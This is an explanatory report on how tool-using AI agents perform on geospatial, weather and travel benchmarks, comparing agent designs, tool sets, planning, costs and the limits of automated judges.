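The model handles a few dozen words, while the tools process the 400 million numbers in the image. Agents that analyse satellite images, such as Google's Geospatial Reasoning agent, need a similar division of work.

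Most existing tools take the data itself as input, not an identifier. *Solving Context Window Overflow in AI Agents* (2025) therefore puts a wrapper around each tool. The wrapper replaces any identifier in the call with the stored data and runs the original tool. If the result is large, the wrapper stores it and returns a new identifier.

The model usually needs some idea of what the data look like. In *Knowledge Graphs as Files* (2026), the software saves every output y as a file and shows the model

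view(y) = y, if y is no longer than B

view(y) = beginning of y + notice + end of y, if y is longer than B

where B is a length limit and the notice gives the full size and the file's location. The model can then write code to search the rest. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) similarly shows a fixed-size preview of tables that may have millions of rows.

A preview may not show errors in the middle of a file, such as a few hundred roads with swapped coordinates, so code should check the whole dataset before the agent uses it. The dataset's identifier should also be kept with its date, units and coordinate order. Without the date, "city_roads" could refer to data from this morning or last year.

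### Reactive, plan-first and multi-agent designs

A *reactive agent* chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one. Researchers call this the ReAct pattern. With a limit of T rounds, it works like this:

```text
context = question
repeat up to T times:
    step = model(context)
    if step is an answer: return step
    result = run(step)
    context = context + step + result
return model(context + "answer now")
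```

This design suits tasks in which one result determines the next step. If the café is closed, the agent can look for another before requesting a route. But the model has to run at every step, and the context keeps growing.

A *plan-first agent* writes a plan before its first data call and then carries it out:

```text
plan = model(question)
results = empty
for each step in plan:
    results = results + run(step, results)
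return model(question + results)
```

Planning first suits routine jobs with known steps, such as checking the same commute every morning, and it lets a person review the plan before anything runs. In its simplest form, this approach can't respond to surprises, so the agent would still plan a drive to the closed café. Planning first doesn't always help with complex tasks either. In *AgentFloor* (2026), a prompt that separated planning from execution lowered the score of every model tried with it.

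A *multi-agent system* divides the task between several agents, each with its own context:

```text
subtasks = planner(question)
note = empty
for each subtask:
    work = reactive_agent(subtask + note)
    note = summary(work)
return combine(all work)
```

Splitting work among several agents suits tasks with largely separate parts, such as researching hotels in ten cities. Those agents can even work at the same time, without passing notes to each other. The coast question is harder to split because the weather agent needs the arrival time from the traffic agent. It can request the right forecast from a note that gives "arrival 6:25 pm", but not from one that mentions only heavy traffic.

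### When do several agents help?

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, explain the benefit of several agents by what these notes keep and leave out. They define the gain from replacing an agent's full context M with a note m as

G = H(M | m) − β × Δ(m)

Δ(m) = I(M; Y | X) − I(m; Y | X)

H(M | m) is the amount of information in M that the note leaves out, which counts as a benefit because the next agent has less to read. X is the next agent's subtask, and Y is the result it should produce. I(M; Y | X) measures how much information M provides about Y once X is known, so Δ(m) is the useful information missing from the note. The weight β is larger for stronger models, on the theory that they can find what they need in a long context and so benefit less from a short note.

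Yu and colleagues tested this idea in July 2026 with three models on five benchmarks. They compared a multi-agent system with a single agent that followed the same plan but kept everything in one context. The table shows the difference in percentage points, where a positive number means the multi-agent system did better.

| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | +19.4 | +15.7 | +2.3 |
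| Collecting facts into a table | +7.9 | +6.3 | +2.8 |
| Travel plans: common-sense checks | +1.1 | +18.3 | +2.8 |
| Online shopping | +8.0 | +8.6 | −0.3 |
| Office work across several apps | −0.5 | −8.6 | −1.4 |
| Travel plans: hard constraints | +1.7 | +16.1 | −23.3 |

Using several agents helped when a short note between them was enough, as in the household tasks, where the second agent mainly needed to know where an object was. It worked less well for office work, which depends on exact identifiers and times from earlier steps. Both travel rows come from the TravelPlanner benchmark. Its common-sense checks mostly concern one part of a trip, such as whether a restaurant choice is valid. The strongest model did far better with everything in one context on the hard constraints, such as the total budget, which depend on the whole itinerary.

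The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of multi-agent systems, because following a fixed plan can hurt a single agent. On the household tasks, Qwen3.5-27B succeeded 89.5% of the time as a multi-agent system and 90.3% as a single agent with no imposed plan. Qwen2.5-7B still did much better as a multi-agent system, succeeding 54.5% of the time compared with 36.6% as a single agent. Yu and colleagues also didn't measure β, and they judged from each task's structure how much a note would need to contain. The results therefore support the general idea better than the exact formula. For a trip with a shared budget and fixed deadlines, a capable model working alone is the safer choice.

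### What separates strong agents from weak ones

*MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests reactive agents on 104 tasks, using 28 live MCP servers with 250 tools. In one task, the user wants a week of hiking and camping that starts and ends in Denver. The agent has to use Google Maps, a weather service and a national parks service to choose three parks by driving time, flag any day with more than a 50% chance of rain, and find campsites and visitor-centre hours. The request doesn't name any of the tools, and the researchers added ten irrelevant servers to every task.

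Software checked whether each call was valid. A language model, o4-mini, scored the rest from 0 to 1, including whether the agent made calls in the right order (dependency awareness) and whether it avoided repeats and ran independent calls together (efficiency). These are the results for four of the 20 models:

| Model | Calls that fit the schema | Dependency awareness | Efficiency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
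| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o | 98.3% | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.8% | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 99.3% | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.75 |

GPT-4o and GPT-5 wrote valid tool calls almost equally often, but GPT-5 was much better at planning them. o3 had the highest efficiency score, at only 0.36. Because o4-mini both generated the tasks and judged the planning, the large gaps between models' planning scores are more reliable than the small ones.

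*MCP-Persona* (June 2026) tests agents on 173 tasks in personal apps such as email, Slack and Instagram. Some tasks also require the map service Amap. In the main comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest at 38.7%, followed by GPT-5 at 37.0%. Much stronger models have come out since, so the kinds of mistakes the agents made are more informative than their scores.

Many of the failures were again in planning. In one task, an agent had to use a colleague's phone number to look up her user ID before making her the host of a meeting. Weaker models skipped the lookup and entered the phone number as the ID or made up an ID. Removing irrelevant tools helped only a little. When Wang, Niu and colleagues gave agents only the tools from the servers a task needed, accuracy rose by about 2 to 4 percentage points for four of five models and fell slightly for GPT-5.

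## How much do specialised tools add to what a model can do?

*MCP-Bench* and *MCP-Persona* compared the scores of different models given the same tools, so neither measures how well a model would have scored without the tools. Measuring that requires keeping the model fixed and changing the tools, as *Google Earth AI Geospatial Reasoning Agent* (Slonim, Slobodkin and colleagues, October 2026) did with Google's agent for questions about the Earth's surface.

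The Geospatial Reasoning agent runs on Gemini and plans before it acts. It can analyse satellite images in Google Earth Engine, Google's online archive of satellite and other map data, look up population and health statistics, find places and routes in Google Maps, and request weather and flood forecasts. It loads skills on demand and passes large datasets by reference. During the tests it loaded 23 skills and called 62 different tools. *Earth AI* (Bell, Aides and colleagues, 2025) presented an earlier, reactive version. Google tried that version on 100 factual questions and 10 crisis scenarios, but it was hard to tell whether the agent had analysed any data or only summarised what was already on the web.

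### Four set-ups, one model

Slonim and colleagues compared four set-ups, each of which adds something to the one above it:

| Set-up | What the model could use |
|---|---|
| No tools | Only what it learned in training |
| Basic tools | Google Search, Google Maps and Python without internet access |
| Specialised tools | The agent's skills and tools, in a reactive loop |
| Specialised tools with planning | The complete agent, with its planning stage and its rules for handling problems |

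Every set-up was run with both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash, a newer and cheaper model, and each question was asked three times. A run that took more than 100 model calls or 30 minutes scored zero.

In early trials of the basic set-up, the model kept writing Python code to contact outside services that the code couldn't reach, until it hit a limit. To help, the researchers told the model that Python was offline and capped its searches at 25 per question. They also asked for a "best effort" answer to every question in every set-up, so they wouldn't score refusals as failures of reasoning.

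### The four benchmarks

Google built two of the benchmarks itself. *GeoExpertQueries* has 76 open-ended test questions based on problems that practitioners face. One published example asks how easily women in Sierra Leone can reach emergency maternity care. A good analysis assigns speeds to roads and terrain, works out the fastest route to a hospital from every 100-metre square in the country, and counts the women who live more than two hours away.

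Three experts who knew nothing about the agent's tools each wrote a workflow for every question, and a language model merged the three into one reference. Sometimes the workflows could not be merged. For a question about water quality, for example, two experts relied on satellite images while the third accepted only measurements from the water intakes. Gemini 3.8 Flash then compared the trajectory of each run with the reference three times, giving it 0, 0.5 or 1 each time, and the run's score is the average.

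*GeoKTools* has 220 test questions, each of which needs one to four types of tool. The researchers generated the questions from templates, and a program computes the right answers.

The other two benchmarks come from outside the project. *The Cloud-Based Geospatial Benchmark* (CBGB; Cardille, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) has 45 questions with numerical answers, on subjects such as deforestation and wildfire damage. An answer is correct only if it matches the reference to two significant figures. If the reference is 4,730 hectares, 4,700 passes and 4,900 fails. Google used 44 of the questions and left out one because it needed hours of computation.

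*Towards LLM Agents for Earth Observation* (Kao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces *UnivEARTH*, a set of 140 yes/no questions taken from NASA articles, such as whether Los Angeles had more nitrogen dioxide in its air than San Diego from 2018 to 2019.

### The county farthest from Carhenge

One GeoKTools question asks which county in Nebraska is farthest from Carhenge, a replica of Stonehenge made of old cars, and what the median age in that county was in 2019. The program that computes the reference answer works in four steps:

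1. It fetches the boundaries of all the counties in Nebraska.
2. It looks up the coordinates of Carhenge.
3. It measures the distance from Carhenge to each county and picks the largest.
4. It looks up the 2019 median age for that county.

The answer is Richardson County, where the median age is 47.7. Answering the question requires three types of tool: one for boundaries and distances, one for places and one for public statistics.

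A model can score well without tools. Carhenge is in western Nebraska and Richardson County is in the state's southeastern corner, so a model that has learned the map can name the county. It probably hasn't memorised the median age to one decimal place, but a guess of 46 would be close. The judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scores each of the two answers between 0 and 1 and averages the scores. If it gave 1 for the county and 0.8 for the age, the model would score 0.9 without looking anything up. A model that named the wrong county would also score zero for the age.

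### What the tools added

These are the scores out of 100. Each benchmark has its own scoring method, so the rows for different benchmarks aren't comparable.

| Benchmark | Gemini model | No tools | Basic tools | Specialised tools | With planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoExpertQueries | 3.1 Pro | 0.0 | 2.3 | 50.8 | 47.6 |
| GeoExpertQueries | 3.8 Flash | 0.0 | 3.3 | 52.2 | 62.7 |
| GeoKTools | 3.1 Pro | 37.1 | 37.8 | 84.5 | 81.6 |
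| GeoKTools | 3.8 Flash | 40.5 | 40.0 | 86.0 | 85.9 |
| CBGB | 3.1 Pro | 14.4 | 13.6 | 84.8 | 84.8 |
| CBGB | 3.8 Flash | 12.9 | 19.7 | 87.9 | 86.4 |
| UnivEARTH | 3.1 Pro | 86.9 | 96.7 | 97.9 | 89.5 |
| UnivEARTH | 3.8 Flash | 93.6 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 98.1 |

On every benchmark except UnivEARTH, most of the gain came from the specialised tools. On GeoKTools overall, the model scored no higher with basic tools than from memory alone. Basic tools raised Flash's score from 43.7 to 51.6 on questions that needed one type of tool, but lowered it from 35.6 to 29.4 on questions that needed four. With specialised tools, Flash scored 84.0 on the four-tool questions. The one-tool and four-tool groups come from only seven and six templates respectively, so the exact differences within them may be noise.

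Planning helped in only one case, raising Flash's score on the expert questions by 10.5 points, about twice the spread between runs without planning (±5.4). Most of the gain came from questions about disasters, where the score rose from 45.6 to 66.0. Without a plan, Flash started a third of its runs on those questions by loading only the web search skill. Most of these runs never analysed map data, and they scored below 10 on average.

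Pro did slightly worse with planning, apparently because it followed the plan and the rules too closely. One rule tells the agent to give up on a data request after more than three failed calls to the same tool. Flash was more likely to write its own code when the plan failed. *AgentFloor* also found that planning first can hurt performance, so developers should test planning with the model they intend to use.

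The comparison can't separate the effect of the plan from the effect of the rules that come with it. One of these rules forbids the agent from falling back on web search when a dedicated data source is available. Web search went wrong in many of Flash's runs, so this rule alone might account for much of the 10.5 points.

### When the better system is cheaper

The table gives the average cost of the model per question, in US cents. It leaves out what Earth Engine and other services charge.

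| Benchmark | Gemini model | No tools | Basic tools | Specialised tools | With planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoExpertQueries | 3.1 Pro | 2.8 | 11.5 | 51.2 | 68.8 |
| GeoExpertQueries | 3.8 Flash | 1.0 | 4.4 | 16.7 | 19.9 |
| GeoKTools | 3.1 Pro | 2.4 | 57.5 | 41.0 | 36.0 |
| GeoKTools | 3.8 Flash | 1.2 | 11.2 | 14.7 | 12.2 |
| CBGB | 3.1 Pro | 2.5 | 51.4 | 14.0 | 15.1 |
| CBGB | 3.8 Flash | 1.7 | 13.2 | 11.0 | 9.3 |

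On CBGB, Pro cost 51.4 cents per question with basic tools and 15.1 cents as the complete agent, which scored six times higher. Because the CBGB score is the share of questions answered correctly, we can also work out the cost of a correct answer:

basic tools: $0.514 / 0.136 = $3.78

complete agent: $0.151 / 0.848 = $0.18

A model without the right tool keeps searching and recalculating, and the developer pays for every attempt. The complete agent also cost less than the basic-tools setup for Flash on CBGB and for Pro on GeoKTools.

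In the complete agent, Flash scored 15.1 points higher than Pro on the expert questions and cost less than a third as much. Planning added only about three cents to the cost of each expert question.

### How far to trust the comparison

The scoring rule accounts for the zero in what looks like the strongest result, the jump from 0 to 52.2 on the expert questions. The judge gives no credit for an analysis that doesn't use data retrieved by a tool, so a model without tools scores zero even if it remembers the right answer. The judge also gives zero if the model relies entirely on an ordinary web lookup where the question calls for geospatial analysis. With basic tools, the models scored zero in every run on more than 80% of the questions. A published figure from a web search might be enough for somebody who only wants to know how many women in Sierra Leone live far from a hospital, but these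 scores wouldn't reflect that.

The judge doesn't check whether the final numbers are right either, because its instructions are to rate the data and the steps and ignore arithmetic errors. An agent could therefore follow the experts' workflow, make a mistake in the last calculation and still get full marks. Slonim and colleagues accept this and describe the agent's output as a first draft for experts to review.

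GeoKTools does check the answers, but its templates are built around operations that the agent's tools support, so a large advantage for the set-ups with those tools was expected, as the paper notes. Its more useful result is that search, maps and offline Python helped little.

Google also evaluated its own product, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was both one of the models tested and the judge. To check the judge, the researchers had three experts rate 69 trajectories without knowing which model or set-up had produced them. The judge agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, the experts scored 0.56 among themselves and 0.57 with the judge included. That is only moderate agreement, which is understandable for questions with several defensible methods. But all 69 trajectories came from the two set-ups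 with specialised tools, so the check can't show whether the judge rates trajectories that use basic tools fairly.

The basic set-up may also be weaker than what a developer would use. Many coding agents can go online, download public satellite images or census tables, and analyse them. The researchers ruled this out because they wanted to measure what specialised tools add to general ones, and a program with internet access could fetch specialised data itself. They left the comparison with online agents for later.

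*CLIMATEAGENT* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared a specialised agent with other systems, all running on GPT-5, on 85 climate-science tasks. Each task required retrieving data from online archives and writing a report. The specialised agent scored 8.32 out of 10, GitHub Copilot, a general coding agent, scored 6.27, and a simpler baseline that wrote up to four programs and kept the first one that worked scored 3.26. The specialised agent's advantage varied a lot by topic. On drought, it scored 8.57 and the simple baseline scored 7.87. On tropical cyclones, where the tasks required a dedicated storm-tracking program, it scored 7.85 and the baseline scored 0.00. GPT-4o marked the reports, so the scores also depend on an automated judge. Still, Copilot's result suggests that a general agent with access to data could close much of the gap that Google measured.

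### What the outside questions settle

Several of these objections don't apply to CBGB. Other people wrote its questions, and its answers are numbers marked by a simple rule. A model that remembers the right number gets full credit. Flash answered 12.9% of the questions correctly from memory, 19.7% with basic tools and 87.9% with specialised tools. The gap is far too large to blame on a biased judge or a rule against answering from memory.

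The strict marking makes the gap look wider. When Slonim and colleagues let the GeoKTools judge give partial credit on CBGB, the set-ups without specialised tools gained 31 to 41 points, while those with them gained about 8. So many of the answers marked wrong were reasonable estimates. A rough figure for the area burned in a wildfire may be good enough for a news story, though not for an insurance claim.

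CBGB is also only partly independent of Google. Its code is in a Google repository, and one of its authors, Simon Ilyushchenko, reviewed Google's evaluation before publication. More importantly, the questions suit Earth Engine, which only the set-ups with specialised tools could use. In the original study, Cardille and colleagues had models write Earth Engine code and correct it after errors, and the best scored 71%. They allowed up to three attempts and Google allowed one, so the results aren't directly comparable. But 71% with 2025 models suggests that access to Earth Engine explains much of the gain on CBGB. A developer might get most of that gain without Google's full set of 62 tools.

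### How the benchmarks aged

UnivEARTH was hard when it came out. In 2025, the best model in the study by Kao and colleagues answered only 33% of the questions correctly when it had to write Earth Engine code, mainly because most of the code failed to produce an answer. Without internet access, the best model reached 49%. Eighteen months later, Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 93.6% correctly with no tools.

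The main reason seems to be that the answers are in published NASA articles, which models may have read in training and can find by searching. Some questions are also easy to guess, such as whether Cambodia lost forest between 2001 and 2014. The instructions probably contributed too. The 2025 study let models answer "inconclusive" when unsure and counted this as a miss, whereas Google's "best effort" request discouraged that answer.

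An agent can now score lower on UnivEARTH when it analyses the data itself than when it searches the web. Pro scored 96.7 with basic tools, mostly by searching the web, and 89.5 as the complete agent. The complete agent loaded its Earth Engine skill in about 61% of cases, and its calls or code sometimes failed. But a user who wants to know whether a lake has shrunk this year needs the data analysis, because there is no article about it to find yet.

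A benchmark can stay difficult for longer if models must do the analysis as well as give the answer. *Towards LLM Agents for Earth Observation* (Kao, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) presents an expanded version of UnivEARTH with 408 questions, which models had to answer by writing Earth Engine code. GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 60% after several rounds of correcting their code, not far above the 50% expected from guessing on yes/no questions. These models are older than the ones Google tested, so newer ones may do better.

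Four of CBGB's reference answers were out of date when Google ran the benchmark, because the data behind them had changed. The operators of the European Sentinel-2 satellites had reprocessed old images, and the boundary of a protected area had been redrawn. The researchers updated the four answers. Otherwise, an agent that used current data could have lost up to 9 points out of 100 for correct answers, while a model that had memorised the old answers would have benefited.

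Because of this, researchers need to recheck the answers to geographical questions from time to time. Google's published answers for GeoKTools date from 23 September 2026, and some will also go out of date. To keep future models from learning the answers, Google has published only 25 of the expert questions and 85 of the GeoKTools questions and kept the test questions private. This also means outsiders can't repeat the main results.

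### Weather questions with and without tools

Google's evaluation reveals little about forecasts. The agent loaded its weather forecasting skills on fewer than 3% of the expert questions. Varambally, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Zephyrus*, tested weather directly. Their team at the University of California, San Diego, which received part of its funding from Google, wrote 2,230 questions about global weather records from 1979 to 2022. The agent could read the records, convert between place names and coordinates, run a forecasting model and a climate simulator, and look up historical averages. Five models answered the questions with and without these tools:

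| Model | Correct without tools | Correct with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 17.6% | 58.9% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 17.0% | 61.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.7% | 52.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 13.3% | 56.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.4% | 44.2% |

The right-hand column shows results for a reactive agent, which works step by step. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-30B did better, at 56.0% and 51.2%, when they wrote one complete program instead.

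The tools make a large difference for all five models, but the questions are almost impossible to answer without them. A typical question asks which continent had the highest average surface temperature in a certain period, and identifies the period only by a position in the dataset, such as 54746. Without the dataset, a model can't tell what date is meant. The instructions also forbade it to decline, so it had to guess. The middle column therefore measures guessing more than knowledge of the weather.

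Varambally and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b on half of the questions, removing one tool at a time. The model answered 56.7% correctly with all its tools, 44.3% without the forecasting model and 37.2% without the place-name tool. To report the temperature in a country, an agent has to know which part of the map to read, and the place-name tool provides this.

Removing the climate simulator barely changed the overall score, and it raised the score on some forecasting questions. The language model sometimes used the simulator for short-term forecasts, although its instructions recommended the forecasting model. An extra tool can therefore make some results worse, even in a set this small.

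When the researchers replaced the forecasts with the weather that actually occurred, the agent's score on medium-difficulty questions rose from 60.5% to 83.2%. Its score on the hardest questions, which included writing forecast reports and predicting disasters, didn't improve.

One of those hard questions gave GPT-5.2 data up to 13 December 2003 and asked where extreme weather would strike about two days later. The agent ran a forecast and looked for the lowest air pressure and the strongest winds on Earth. Nothing met its definition of an extreme event, so it loosened the definition twice, until a deep low over the North Pacific qualified. It then predicted a storm for Alaska and the Russian region of Kamchatka. The correct answer was a storm that affected more than 15 states in the continental United States, from Texas to Virginia. That storm never had the lowest pressure on the globe,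 and the agent examined only storms that did.

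## How well do agents handle real travel and map requests?

The questions about counties, wildfires and weather records came from researchers, experts and templates. People using a map app ask shorter questions, often aloud while driving, such as whether there is a traffic jam on a certain avenue. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built the *MobilityBench* test from six months of voice queries to Amap, where most of the team works. It contains 100,000 requests drawn from those queries, covering more than 350 cities in 22 countries.

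| Kind of request | Share | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Basic information | 36.6% | Tomorrow's weather in Wuhan |
| Information that depends on a route | 9.6% | Arrival time at the airport when leaving now |
| Basic route planning | 42.5% | A drive from one place to another, perhaps with stops |
| Route planning with preferences | 11.3% | A drive that avoids tolls |

The question "Can I drive to the coast by six?" would belong in the second row. One of Amap's examples is the question of whether someone who leaves at six can reach a concert by seven.

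Song and colleagues removed ambiguous or incomplete requests because the agents couldn't ask users questions. They also removed requests whose answers they couldn't verify with Amap's tools. The remaining requests are real but clearer and more complete than what Amap receives. The team tested agents on 7,098 of them, spread as evenly as possible over 11 narrower types. An agent's overall score therefore doesn't show what share of everyday requests it would get right.

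### The replay sandbox

Because live traffic changes between runs, Song and colleagues recorded Amap's replies while they worked out the reference answers. During a test, a *replay sandbox* intercepts each tool call and returns the recorded reply.

The sandbox first checks the call against the tool's schema. It then puts coordinates and times into a standard format and looks for a recorded call with the same arguments. If there is none, it tries a similar place name or the nearest recorded point within a set distance. If that fails too, the call counts as an error.

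Using recorded replies makes runs comparable, but it leaves out some of the hardest parts of the job. No road closes halfway through a test, so an agent never has to notice that its route is out of date. The map service never goes down or limits requests. An agent that sends slightly wrong coordinates may still get the reply for the right point, whereas a live service might have matched them to another road. A sensible call can also fail because no reply was recorded for it. The reference answers come from Amap, so an agent that passes has matched Amap's predicted arrival time, which may differ from the actual one.

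In *Beyond Itinerary Planning*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of freezing in TravelBench, another benchmark built on Amap requests, by running four models with recorded replies and again with live tools. No model's average score changed by more than 0.31 points out of 100. But only 23 to 61% of the calls in the frozen runs matched a recorded one, and a language model made up replies to the rest. The judge rated how well the agent planned and whether its answer matched the tool results, so a made-up train time wouldn't have lowered the score.

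### Valid calls and wrong answers

Song and colleagues scored several stages of each run separately. These are the results for five of the 11 models, all working as reactive agents:

| Model | Calls that fit the schema | Needed tools called | Complete answer delivered | Answer meets every requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.7% | 75.0% | 84.4% | 69.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98.2% | 82.2% | 85.0% | 68.9% |
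| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97.5% | 83.7% | 80.2% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.5% | 76.2% | 79.1% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 94.5% | 72.8% | 63.8% | 53.8% |

Across all the models and both kinds of agent, 94 to 99% of calls fit the schema, but only 54 to 69% of final answers met every requirement. Part of this gap arises because one request can take several calls, and any of them can be invalid. If each call has a 97% chance of being valid, three calls will all be valid about 91% of the time (0.97³). Most of the gap therefore comes from calls that fit the schema but were wrong, calls that were never made, and mistakes in the final answer.

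Gemini 3 Pro gave a complete answer to 84.4% of requests and a correct one to 69.1%. About 18% of its complete answers therefore broke at least one requirement, though a user would have had no obvious reason to doubt them.

Requests for routes with preferences failed most often, although Song and colleagues published the results for each kind of request only as charts. Amap's route tools have options for some preferences, such as avoiding motorways or reducing the number of transfers, but not for others. For example, one user wanted the route to the airport with the fewest traffic lights, and the driving tool has no option for that. Requests with preferences are a small share of the total, but an agent should be most useful for them, because a user can already get an ordinary route by typing in an address.

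All the models in the test came out in 2025, and newer ones may pass more often. *LiveGeo* (2026), a benchmark from November, tested some newer models, but with different tasks and measures. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 97.1% for judging whether a trip was feasible, but only about 19 to 21% on most measures of the route. GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8-Max did better on the routes. Kimi K3 scored highest for using tools efficiently, at 69.1%, but passed only about 6% on most route measures, so an agent that makes few calls may also have done little of the work.

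### Reactive or plan-first?

Song and colleagues ran every model both as a reactive agent and as a plan-first agent. The table shows how many final answers met every requirement:

| Model | Reactive | Plan-first | Change with planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 53.8% | 59.6% | +5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.2% | 65.8% | +3.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.9% | 59.8% | −2.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 66.7% | 64.2% | −2.5 |
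| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.9% | 63.1% | −5.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.1% | 62.8% | −6.3 |

The reactive agent did better with seven of the 11 models, but the average difference across all 11 was less than two percentage points. Reactive agents also process about 35% more input because their context keeps growing. A developer with many routine requests might accept slightly more failures from a non-reactive agent in exchange for processing less input.

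With Gemini 3 Pro, the plan-first agent identified the type of request more accurately than the reactive agent (96% compared with 84%) but called fewer of the needed tools (64% compared with 75%). For all 11 models, planning reduced the share of needed tools called, probably because the plans left out steps that a reactive agent would have added after seeing a result. However, plan-first agents did best on routes with preferences. A condition such as "no tolls" is in the request from the start, so the agent can include it in the plan.

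Planning also had mixed effects in Google's evaluation, where it helped Gemini 3.8 Flash on the expert questions but not Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two studies tested different kinds of planning. According to Slonim and colleagues, Google's agent can depart from its plan as results arrive, while the plans in *MobilityBench* were fixed. Google's questions also require the agent to choose among many data sources, and it may never recover if it starts with the wrong one. A typical route request needs only a few tool calls, and the right next call often depends on the last result, for example when a search returns three places with the same name.

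Planning may help when the difficulty is visible in the question and hurt when it appears only in the results. That would fit both sets of findings, but it can't be the whole explanation, because planning helped Claude Opus 4.5 and hurt Gemini 3 Pro on the same Amap requests.

Researchers could settle this by running the same models on both kinds of question with no plan, a fixed plan and a plan the agent can revise, keeping the tools and rules the same. If a revisable plan removed the losses on route requests, the rigidity of the fixed plans would be the cause. If Gemini still did worse, the cause would more likely be the way it follows plans.

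### MapEval and better orchestration

Agents were much weaker at map questions in January 2025, when *MapEval* (Dihan, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) tested models from the previous year. The benchmark has 700 multiple-choice questions about places in 54 countries. Of these, 400 come with a picture of a map. The other 300 come in two versions. One supplies the necessary map data as text, and the other requires a reactive agent to find the data with map tools.

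With tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest at 64.0%, followed by GPT-4 Turbo at 53.7%. GPT-4o-mini scored 23.0%, about the same as guessing among four options. It reached 51.0% when given the text, so its main difficulty was getting the data.

The human baseline of 86.7% was measured on the version of the test that supplies the text. Two members of the research team who hadn't written the questions took it, and the paper reports the better attempts. Nobody measured how well people do with the map tools, so the 23-point gap between people and the best tool-using agent compares scores on two different tasks. On 20 questions that the text didn't contain enough information to answer, people scored 65%, below Gemini 1.5 Pro's 85%.

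Some of the models' weaknesses were easy to fix. A calculator raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on straight-line distances from 51% to 85%.

In *MapAgent*, Hasan, Dihan and colleagues (2025), a group that includes several of MapEval's creators, kept the questions but changed the *orchestration*, the software that decides which tool runs when. They used a planner to divide up each question and a separate agent to handle the map tools. They also replaced Google's individual map functions with four broader tools. One question is how long it takes to drive from a hotel in Wellington to a park, on to a university and back to the hotel. A single call to MapAgent's trip tool returns every leg. Two competing systems used the route tool, which covers one leg at a time, and got the wrong total.

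With this design, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored slightly higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much newer and stronger model, had scored as a plain reactive agent:

| Type of question | GPT-3.5 Turbo, reactive | GPT-3.5 Turbo in MapAgent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about a place | 39.1% | 88.2% | 68.8% |
| Places nearby | 22.9% | 77.1% | 55.4% |
| Routes | 33.3% | 68.2% | 65.2% |
| Trips with several stops | 19.4% | 49.2% | 71.6% |
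| Unanswerable questions | 15.0% | 20.0% | 55.0% |
| Overall | 27.3% | 66.3% | 64.0% |

Better orchestration made up for the weaker model on tasks that were mostly lookups, but Claude was still far ahead at planning trips and recognising that a question had no answer. In a separate test, accuracy fell from 77.4% to 56.4% when Hasan and colleagues removed the two-level structure, and to 39.4% when they also replaced their broader tools with Google's individual functions. The broader tools therefore contributed almost as much as the two-level structure.

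*Spatial-Agent* (Bao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the model turn each question into a graph of steps before running anything. The graph must contain no loops, and each step must produce a kind of data that the next one accepts. GPT-4o-mini scored 45.2% this way, compared with 41.2% when simply told to plan first and 33.0% as a reactive agent. GPT-5 scored 71.9%.

These totals leave out the 20 unanswerable questions. Without them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's original score would be 64.6%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's score in MapAgent would be about 71%, almost level with GPT-5 in Spatial-Agent. But GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 34.6% in Spatial-Agent. Each team built its own tools, which may explain much of the difference. This is more plausible because Bao and colleagues traced most of the errors they examined to poor data or mismatched search results. A MapEval score without a description of the tools is therefore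 weak evidence about the model.

### When the agent has to ask, or give up

TravelBench tests agents on Amap requests from August to November 2025. Cheng and colleagues chose 500 that an agent can complete alone, 500 that require a conversation with the user and 100 that it can't complete with the ten tools provided. GPT-4.1 plays the user, with a profile based on real, anonymised preferences that the agent can discover only by asking.

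The researchers sorted the requests by running Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.1 three times each on every request. A request counted as needing a conversation if the agent asked the user something in all six runs. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of a sample of these labels. Still, the labels reflect when those two models tend to ask questions, which may have helped GPT-5.1 when it was tested.

For the first two groups, a judge model rates each run from 1 to 5 on several criteria, and the score is usually

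(average rating − 1) / 4 × share of tool calls that were valid

An agent with an average rating of 4 that got one call in ten wrong would score 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675, or 67.5 out of 100. For the impossible requests, the score is the share the agent recognised as impossible in its first response.

| Model | Can complete alone | Needs a conversation | Impossible | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 82.6 | 62.6 | 83.7 | 76.3 |
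| GPT-5.1 | 73.8 | 71.3 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.3 | 82.8 | 51.3 | 72.5 |
| Kimi K2 (September 2025) | 61.6 | 50.0 | 94.0 | 68.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.9 | 65.6 | 35.0 | 57.2 |

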